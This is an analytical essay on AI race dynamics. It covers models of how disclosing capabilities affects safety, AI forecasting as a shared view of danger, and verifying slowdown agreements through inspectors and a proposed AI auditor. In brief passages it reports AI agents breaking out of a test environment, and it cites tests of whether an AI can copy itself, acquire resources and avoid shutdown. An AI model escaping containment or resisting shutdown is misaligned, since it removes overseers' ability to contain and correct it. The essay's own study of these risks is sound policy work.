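If A's capability is 0.8, its rival's is 0.6, and enmity is 1, A's lead is 0.2, its safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, A's safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

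With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the average probability of disaster is 2/3, because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are one-third apart on average, so the winner's safety level averages one-third. The paper's general formula for n teams is 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) when μ is less than e. For two teams at full enmity, it approaches the same figure as μ approaches 1.

With no information, both teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains εes/μ. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε, so it loses ε/2 on average. The gain equals the loss when s = μ / (2e). With μ and e both equal to 1, the safety level is 1/2 and the probability of disaster is 1/2, which again agrees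 with the paper.

Public information therefore raises the risk from 1/2 to 2/3. The increase comes from teams learning their own capability, because the risk is also 2/3 in the private setting, where each team knows only its own. In that setting, suppose each team's safety level is half its capability, so that its score is also half its capability. A team with capability c that chooses safety level s then beats its rival with probability 2(c − s). Its expected payoff is 2s(c − s), which is highest when s is half of c, so neither team gains by changing. The winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety level averages 1/3, so the risk is 2/3.

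In this example, all of the extra danger comes from teams learning their own capabilities, and learning about the rival adds nothing. This matters for policy because AI companies already know a lot about their own models. A disclosure rule would move them from private to public information, and the effect of that depends on the numbers. The paper's formulas give these disaster probabilities for two teams:

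| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Disclosure makes no difference in the first row, increases the danger in the second and reduces it in the third. Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are low, but they summarize their results as showing that the danger grows with what teams know. Their formulas support the narrower claim that teams are safest when they know nothing, and that if they already know their own capabilities, disclosure is most likely to do harm when enmity is high.

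### Why closeness is dangerous

With public information, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Two strong teams might each take good precautions if they knew only their own strength. Once they learn that they are equally strong, neither can take those precautions, because the other would win by being slightly less careful. With private information, a team takes large risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is reckless only when every team is weak. As μ grows, the chance that two teams are both weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², but the chance that they are close in capability falls only in proportion to 1/μ, so public information is worse in the second row of the table.

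More competitors make a close race more likely. With five teams and μ equal to 1, the top two are only one-sixth apart on average, so with full enmity the risk under public information rises to 5/6.

All this relies on a sharp cutoff. A team that is ahead by a thousandth of a point wins for certain, so a team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a sliver of safety. A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, calls this jump a cliff and argues that it drives the race to the bottom. The post replaces it with a probability of winning that changes smoothly with effort. A developer should then move resources from safety to speed only if

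(percentage fall in the chance that its AI is safe) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < the share of value it expects to lose if the rival wins.

That share can't exceed 1 unless a rival's victory is worse than a disaster. Cutting corners is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of a safe result, even if the rival's success is worth nothing. A cut that makes a safe result 10 percent less likely and victory 5 percent more likely isn't worth making. If the rival is equally careful and its success is worth half as much as the developer's own, the percentage rise has to be more than twice the fall. At the edge of a cliff, though, cutting corners raises the chance of winning so much that almost any cut is worth making.

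One commenter on the post doubts that such cliffs are common, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can still gain a lot. Another points out that developers earn money and influence from each slightly better model, so a race with hundreds of small rewards may be more realistic than one with a single finish line.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the model without the cliff. Two states have randomly assigned capabilities, choose safety levels and dislike each other's success, as before. But a higher score now only improves a state's odds:

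chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows without limit, the cliff returns and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a race to superintelligence, with high technological uncertainty corresponding to a low m.

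The effect of luck is easiest to see when two rivals know that they are exactly equal. With a cliff, neither takes any precautions. With luck, a state that lowers its safety level by ε raises its chance of winning by only εm/4, the slope of the formula when the scores are level. Victory instead of defeat is again worth es, and the cost is again ε/2, so the two balance when s = 2 / (em), with a cap of 1. The calculation has the same form as the one for teams with no information, because in both cases a state can't tell whether a small cut would change the result. With full enmity, the numbers are:

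| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.04 |

Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, because the weaker one sees that recklessness would gain it little and the stronger one can be careful and still expect to win. States that turn out to be close cut their precautions. This harm outweighs the benefit when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high, but not when luck matters more. In the paper's main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is the most dangerous setting when decisiveness is below about 6, and public information is the most dangerous above that. So in that simulation, disclosure does harm only when a state that dropped every precaution would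 beat an equally capable and fully careful rival more than 99 percent of the time.

Private information is worse in a less decisive race because weak states don't know how strong their rivals are. A state that knows only that it is weak takes risks in case its rival is nearly as weak. If it knew the rival was far ahead, it would see that those risks were pointless. As in the original model, a state that knows no state's capability, not even its own, is always at least as safe as one that knows only its own.

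The paper also models a race in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. With no information and full enmity, states choose half as much safety when both sides' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count, unless they were already at the cap. This version fits current AI better, since a company's agents can break out of a test environment even if the company doesn't win the race.

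### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it tends to rise as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb would take. Work sped up, and the United States later went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

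If AI follows the same path, disclosure that helps at an early stage could do harm near the end. The paper cited, as some reassurance, experts who thought in 2022 that transformative AI was decades away. That is much less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of AI research. A small lead may also compound if the better model speeds up work on the next one, which would make the race more decisive. But several companies can sell good models at once, so coming second is still valuable. Compounding seems more important in a race to superintelligence, while the value of second place seems more important in competition for customers.

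The paper also offers four historical cases:

- **Long-range missiles.** In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4.
- **Nuclear non-proliferation.** Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty that gives them access to peaceful technology instead of trying to catch up.
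- **The space race.** The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite program and was in no hurry. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 it sped up, and it put its own satellite into orbit within four months.
- **South Africa.** Its government built six nuclear weapons in secret between the 1970s and 1990 without provoking a race.

These cases illustrate the theory but barely test it, because they were chosen to fill the four combinations of large or small gaps and public or private information, and each has other explanations. The paper uses South Africa as its example of a small gap, although South Africa was hardly close to the superpowers. The missile case involves false information as well as secrecy, so it shows mainly that boasting is dangerous. That is still a useful warning for AI, because a company that wants investors, recruits or government contracts also has reasons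 to exaggerate its progress.

In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories published their results for years while continuing to invest in safety, which the original model doesn't predict. They also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

### Rivals that can respond

In both models, each side chooses only once, but real developers can watch one another and react. In January 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too.

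In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the paper on racing and pacing firms, Fudenberg and Koh also ask what happens if a firm can hide a new model until it releases it. As in the repeated slow-or-race game, each firm holds back until it sees its rival race, so a firm that races in secret gets a head start. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and models stay hidden for six months, that firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

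The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger, where pacing can't last unless the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so visibility makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Transparency has a less straightforward effect in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which describes two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If the firms learn slowly enough that the other has stopped, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

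In the paper's next case, each firm suspects its rival of being a type that never stops racing. Faster news about rivals makes stopping first more attractive, since a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for this, neither stops.

In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the reasonable type. Time is measured against how long a nonstop race would last, on average, before disaster struck:

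| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 times as long | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 times as long | The firms race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 times as long | Stopping first is worthwhile |

So a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement that a large improvement would support. The exact figures mean little, since the example assumes extreme distrust and a very dangerous technology. The general problem is more plausible. Two wary companies that promise to stop on the same day may each prefer to wait a week and check whether the other has stopped.

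### Experiments with people and AI models

Evidence about how people behave in such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game played in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize but could suffer a setback, which was more or less likely depending on how often they had chosen the unsafe option. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

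The researchers' planned test found no difference in how careful players were with a maximum of 90 percent or 60 percent. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the most detailed analyses, players had nearly twice the odds of choosing the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

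These patterns suggest that people respond to what they see a rival doing, and perhaps also to the size of the gap. If so, openness could spread caution as well as recklessness. But all the players could follow the race, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more careful if they couldn't. An experiment that hid the scores from half the pairs would test the models much better.

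Researchers could run many such tests cheaply by having AI models play, but the results would be hard to interpret. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven AI models. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Changing how the models had to express their answers could also change their moves, even under the same rules. The models differed greatly in how they responded to opponents and to being ahead or behind, so their play is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

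### Four kinds of shared information

When people propose that AI developers share more information, they may mean any of four things:

- who is ahead
- how dangerous the technology is
- how to make it safe
- whether others are keeping an agreement

Armstrong and colleagues, like Emery-Xu and colleagues, vary only what the teams know about who is ahead. In both models, everyone knows exactly how the risk depends on precautions, every precaution slows a team by a fixed amount, and the teams have no agreement to break. The finding that information can be dangerous is therefore not direct evidence against sharing safety research, accident reports or evidence of compliance.

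The original model implies that sharing safety methods would help. Suppose a new technique halves the speed that a team loses by taking precautions, so that its score is its capability minus s/2. Doubling every score doesn't change who wins, so the result is the same as in a race with μ twice as large. With full enmity, moving from μ = 1 to μ = 2 cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent if capabilities are public, and from 67 to 33 percent if they are private. This assumes that the technique doesn't make the AI more capable, but many safety techniques do. A method that only makes careless development less dangerous would have a less certain effect, because it would also make carelessness more tempting.

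Knowing the danger may not be enough to stop a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities across the board. In the model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

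Facts about a rival's capability can also be evidence of whether it is complying with an agreement. In the pacing model, a firm looks at its rival's hidden models to find out whether the rival is still pacing. Discovering that a competitor has a strong unreleased model could therefore start a race if the companies have no agreement, or help enforce an agreement if they have one.

Who receives the information also matters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power toward internal use, its competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own internal AI research. The paper suggests that developers could give sensitive details about their models to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. The delay protects a company's strategy only temporarily, because rivals still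 learn how close they are once the details are published. An inspector who reported only that each company was within an agreed limit would reveal less. Even then, a company at the limit would know that no complying rival was ahead of it.

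## Can AI forecasts give rivals a shared view of the danger?

Telling rivals how dangerous it is to race might ease the race, though information about who is ahead can make it worse. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that trusted AI forecasters with strong track records "could help to align expectations between parties".

### How the danger changes the game

In the prisoner's dilemma from the slow-or-race example, each developer gets 4 if both slow, 5 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for slowing alone. If racing by either developer creates a probability r of a disaster that leaves both with 0, racing alone is worth 5(1 − r) on average and mutual racing is worth 2(1 − r). Slowing alone is still worth 0.

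When r is below 0.2, racing alone is worth more than 4 and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.2 it becomes an assurance game. If a developer thinks the rival will slow with probability p, slowing is better when

4p > 5(1 − r)p + 2(1 − r)(1 − p), or equivalently p > 2(1 − r) / (1 + 3r).

| Chance of disaster if anyone races (r) | Confidence needed that the rival will slow |
|---|---|
| 10% | No level is enough |
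| 25% | 86% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 12% |

A forecast that raised both developers' estimates of the danger from 10 to 30 percent would therefore turn their dilemma into an assurance game, but each would still need to be about 74 percent sure that the other would show restraint before doing so itself. A forecast that lowered their estimates from 30 to 10 percent could do the reverse. Both would then abandon restraint, even though each would get 4 from mutual restraint and only 1.8 from a race.

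The developers don't have to agree on exactly how high the danger is. If A puts it at 30 percent and B at 60, both would slow, provided each was confident enough that the other would too. But if B puts it at 5 percent, B expects a payoff of 4.75 from racing alone and will race. A will race too if it knows this. A also needs to know what B believes. If A thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that B puts the danger above 20 percent, A can't be more than 60 percent sure that B will slow, which isn't enough for A to slow.

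The severity of the disaster also matters. In this example, the disaster is no worse than slowing alone. If the developers valued it at −95 instead of 0, racing alone would be worse than mutual restraint once r passed 1 percent. People considering human extinction may therefore need to know whether the danger is a tenth of a percent or a few percent, and probabilities that small are the hardest to check.

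### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecasting system is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that using one is like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. Early in 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked competing bots whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15.

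The system starts by searching for current information, because the model's training ended months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how the startup Cassi AI's system generates smaller questions and search queries, collects the results, and filters them for relevance and recency. For the OpenAI question, it might look up whether the company had hired banks and how long other companies took to file after doing so.

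The model then makes an estimate. Metaculus prompts its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer before giving a probability. It also reminds them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sound for questions about share offerings but may be wrong for a technology that is speeding up.

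Next, the system repeats the estimate with several models, or several runs of one model, and combines the answers. If five runs give 8, 10, 12, 15 and 40 percent, the median is 12, so the outlier doesn't distort the result. Cassi's system has another model read the reasoning and produce the final forecast. Combining works best when the estimates are wrong for different reasons, but runs of one model that read the same articles will share many mistakes.

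The last step is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Developers can compare a system's past forecasts with what happened and correct its new ones. If events it gave a 90 percent chance happened only 80 percent of the time, developers should lower its new 90 percent forecasts to 80 percent. This requires a long record of forecasts on similar questions.

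Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He has worked with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggeration makes the average score worse. For events that happen 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 70 percent averages 0.21, while one who says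 100 percent averages 0.30.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) found the superforecasters still modestly ahead. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up.

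ForecastBench now publishes an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Tim Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the ordinary person. Someone who gave a 68.9 percent chance to every outcome that then occurred would score 68.9, so even the best forecasters are far from certainty.

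Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, considers their usual practice of discussing questions and revising answers essential to their accuracy. The institute concedes that it has to adjust for the difference between old and new questions, and that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

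Metaculus compares professional forecasters and bots more directly in its FutureEval series, where both answer the same questions and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point lead corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability of 61 percent when the other team gives it 50.

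Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every bot. Using more bots didn't help either, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The spring comparison, based on 99 questions, also had a wide margin of error. The true gap could have been anywhere from nearly 5 points in the professionals' favor to more than 2 points in the bots' favor.

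Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won. In August, before the contest ended, de Neufville had called such tournaments more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head competitions. Still, the results together are strong evidence that AI can match very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, with much less money and effort.

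### What the tests leave out

Most of those questions were about the near future. The 297 in the spring FutureEval tournament were all about events due by the end of May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Some were about AI or nuclear risks, but over months rather than decades. Metaculus says the Cup has weekly batches of topical questions. Many ForecastBench questions are about how a published series, such as a share price or a count of armed clashes, will change. Others come from prediction markets and are often about new, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those market questions too, but a one-off event is still very different from an unprecedented disaster.

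Forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Suppose a system gives a 1 percent chance to each of 99 unrelated disasters whose true chance is 3 percent. About one time in five, at most one will happen, and the system will look well calibrated. The error would worsen its average Brier score by only 0.0004. A developer can therefore learn almost nothing from a leaderboard about whether a system can tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one.

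The probability r is also awkward to forecast because it is conditional on someone racing. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

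Even a good conditional forecast might not tell companies how much danger racing itself adds. If companies race mainly when AI looks safe, disasters will be fairly uncommon after races, and a forecaster could correctly give a low probability of disaster even if racing adds to the danger. The institute is studying forecasts of this kind of causal effect with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, but nobody can replay an AI race that way.

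AI progress has also been unusually hard to predict. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. In November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single miss like this could be chance, but repeatedly underestimating progress suggests a bias.

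Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that AI-safety forecasters who take steep trend lines seriously have predicted technology much better than politics. For example, in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, but he wrongly expected the internet to split into ideological camps. This weakness in political forecasting is a problem for rivals, who also have to predict whether the other side will keep its word.

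### From accuracy to agreement

Even if a forecaster is accurate, rivals may disagree with it and with each other. The best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's attempts to get people with opposing views of AI to persuade one another.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, and then read other teams' arguments. Organizers offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. No one can score a forecast for 2100 today, so for distant questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

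After four months, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. Neither group had moved far toward the other. If a disaster is worth −95, as in the variation on the slow-or-race example, these estimates fall on opposite sides of the 1 percent threshold. Two developers who held them would be in different games. (The comparison is loose, since the participants were forecasting all AI risk up to 2100 and not the effect of a particular race.)

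The short-term questions, which the institute checked in 2025, didn't settle the argument. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. But across all participants, those who had been more accurate in the short term did not hold systematically different views about long-term danger. So a developer can't simply adopt the risk estimate of the forecasters with the best record.

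The participants might have agreed more if they had spent longer on AI, which was only one of their topics. The institute's next project tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for the source of their disagreement. Over eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

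The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about 1 percentage point. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a few good forecasts will bring rivals together. Asking the same 22 people again would be informative, now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment.

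The skeptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the very long run. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the worried group a 40 percent chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. So they disagreed more about how soon AI could go badly wrong than about whether it could. Short-term facts have little effect on such a disagreement, because the skeptics expected slower change and wanted strong evidence before departing from historical experience, while the worried group thought history was a poor guide to machines more capable than people.

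Since 2025, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly surveyed 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, without asking them to persuade each other. Many of the questions resolve within a few years, so the results will show who was right and whether people change their minds.

In the panel's early surveys, the expert groups gave similar answers on average, but individuals varied widely. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said about 30 percent or less, and another quarter said more than 80. On average, the experts expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", with AI outperforming any human software engineer and finding cures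 for cancer, and 28 percent to say that it had been slow. Averages can make experts seem to agree when they don't, and a company that wants to race can find a respected expert who thinks the danger is small.

AI forecasters might still succeed where people failed. The persuasion studies were limited to human arguments and a few dozen questions, while an AI system could work through thousands of smaller questions and show each side which assumptions matter. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that some questions about AI involve very little luck, so a forecaster that understood the technology well enough could almost know the answer. But people who can't follow the reasoning would have to trust the answer, and the skeptics in 2023 didn't defer to experts when they had the chance.

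### What governments have done with forecasts

Governments have had access to good forecasts for years but have made limited use of them. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a market in which traders would bet on events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

American intelligence agencies opened a classified prediction market for their own staff in 2010 and closed it in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, who studied its history, blamed bureaucratic obstacles more than poor accuracy. Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. According to the *Economist*, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on it in its first year.

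AI could remove one obstacle, the shortage of skilled people. TIME described how the Forecasting Initiative at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, could have an AI system follow hundreds of questions and give human forecasters only those that deserved a closer look. But the magazine quoted a warning that many leaders "will throw the data out the window" if it contradicts their gut feeling.

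These platforms served one government or a group of allies, but rivals have also used a shared forecast. In the late 1970s, countries negotiating the Law of the Sea disagreed about how much to charge companies for mining the deep seabed, an industry that didn't exist yet. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of the industry's costs and profits, and delegates from rich and poor countries came to rely on it. James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation, later described how the model exposed flaws in both sides' proposals and helped them agree on terms.

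The case is encouraging because nobody had experience with seabed mining, just as nobody has experience with superintelligence. But the model dealt with costs that engineers could estimate piece by piece, and the United States still refused to sign the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its mining rules.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about rivals can change what it predicts. In the example with a 30 percent danger, suppose a trusted forecaster announces that each developer will almost certainly race. Both then race, and the forecast comes true. A forecast that both would slow could also have come true. Either forecast would earn an excellent Brier score, so rewarding accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the better outcome. An announcement that each is 60 percent likely to slow would be self-defeating, because that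 is below the 74 percent needed for either to slow, so both would race.

If a forecast of danger persuades everyone to slow down and no disaster follows, critics will say the forecast was wrong, even if slowing down prevented the disaster. Companies and governments spent heavily on fixing their computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the money was wasted. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if nobody slows down, but if the forecast persuades people to slow down, no one can check whether it was right.

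Some forecasts are also deliberate attempts to influence people. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there, and he is uneasy about powerful companies controlling prediction systems. In AI governance, the companies behind these systems have a direct conflict of interest. Google DeepMind and xAI both have systems near the top of ForecastBench, and many of the startups build on models from the frontier companies. Rivals know that a company that wants to keep racing would benefit if its own system predicted that racing was safe.

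### What a useful shared forecast would need

Rivals would have to agree on a forecaster before they knew its answer. Two companies could each choose an AI system, choose a third together, and agree to accept the median forecast. If one company's system gave a suspiciously low forecast, the median would still be at least as high as the lower of the other two. This protects against one biased system, but not against a bias that all three share, such as giving too much weight to the status quo. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents the forecasts and reasoning of three AI systems alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

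To trust AI forecasts of danger, rivals would need to see a track record on closely related questions. They could have the systems forecast security incidents, the results of dangerous-capability tests and the pace of automated research several months ahead, then compare the forecasts with what happened. Good forecasts of car deliveries would be much weaker evidence. Even a strong record on incidents would support a forecast of catastrophe only indirectly, so the systems are likely to be most persuasive about dangers that arise soon and often.

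The questions should also help someone make a decision. De Neufville points out that decision-makers can do little with a single probability, because they need to know why something is likely and what would change that. The answer to "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" doesn't help a company decide what to do next month. Two more useful questions are how likely an AI agent is to cause more than $10 billion in damage within a year if companies use each new model for research immediately, and how likely that is if they wait 60 days. The difference between the two answers would count for or against the waiting period that Amodei wants. The companies could agree in advance on how large a difference would make them adopt it.

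But rivals who only read AI forecasts may miss the benefits of making their own. Harford notes that Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization, presumably because it rewards an open mind. Similarly, a reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* says the main value of planning exercises often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. Staff from rival companies could write the questions together and record their own estimates before seeing the AI forecasts. The persuasion tournament's results suggest that they would still disagree about the distant future, but they might find that they agree about the next year.

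Finally, the forecast would have to become common knowledge, so private briefings would not be enough. Publishing it would show each company that its rivals had seen it, but not whether they believed it. To address this, each company could state publicly, before the forecast comes out, what number would persuade it to slow down if its rivals did the same.

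## Checking that others keep an agreement

A shared forecast might persuade two rivals that both should slow down, but each would still have to find out whether the other had done so. Verification helps most in an assurance game, where a company's only reason to cheat is fear that its rivals are cheating, and good evidence that they are complying removes that reason. To be deterred, a company that would gain by racing alone must also expect that inspectors may well catch it and that being caught will hurt it.

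### How much detection is enough

Suppose a party gains g by cheating and loses L if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay when

dL ≥ g, or equivalently d ≥ g / L.

With the dilemma payoffs from the slow-or-race example, a developer that races while the other slows gets 5 instead of 4, so g is 1. If the rival responds to cheating by racing for two rounds, a developer that is caught loses 4, since each round of mutual racing is worth 2 instead of 4. A 25 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter cheating. If the rival races for only one round, the loss is 2 and inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching the cheater. If the loss is below 1, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

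Inspectors can still catch cheating that they miss at first. If each monthly visit has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure reaches 27 percent after three months and 47 percent after six. But the cheater's lead also grows in that time. A developer that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could react would not expect to face a penalty.

It can take better inspections to reassure a suspicious rival than to deter one that is tempted to cheat. Suppose A's payoff for racing alone is 3, so it will slow down only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B is complying. A starts out thinking B is equally likely to be complying or cheating. If an inspector who never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong, A's confidence that B is complying rises to 1 / (2 − d), where d is the share of violations the inspector catches. If the inspector catches a quarter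 of violations, A's confidence rises to 57 percent, and A still races. The inspector has to catch at least half of violations for a clean report to persuade A to slow down. If the inspector catches 90 percent, A's confidence rises to 91 percent.

What inspectors need to see depends on the promise:

| Promise | Evidence needed | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | How many chips a company has and what they are doing | Chip records and data-centre inspections |
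| No use of a new model for AI research for 60 days | Which models staff and AI agents are using | Internal logs, read by embedded evaluators or an AI auditor |
| No research of a certain kind | What people are working on | Interviews, documents and whistleblowers |

### An auditor that forgets

The records that would prove compliance are often the ones a company most wants to hide. For example, to show that it isn't using a new model for research, a company might have to open its research logs, which could help a rival catch up. Confidential monitoring is meant to solve this problem by letting an inspector see the secret data but report only agreed conclusions. Human inspectors can do this, but they remember what they have read, may later work for a competitor, and can't get through millions of documents.

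An AI auditor could work as follows:

1. A and B agree on the questions, on the AI system that will answer them, and on what would count as a violation.
2. A puts its records, such as code, messages and logs of computing jobs, into a sealed computing environment that neither company controls alone.
3. The auditor reads everything and asks for records that seem to be missing.
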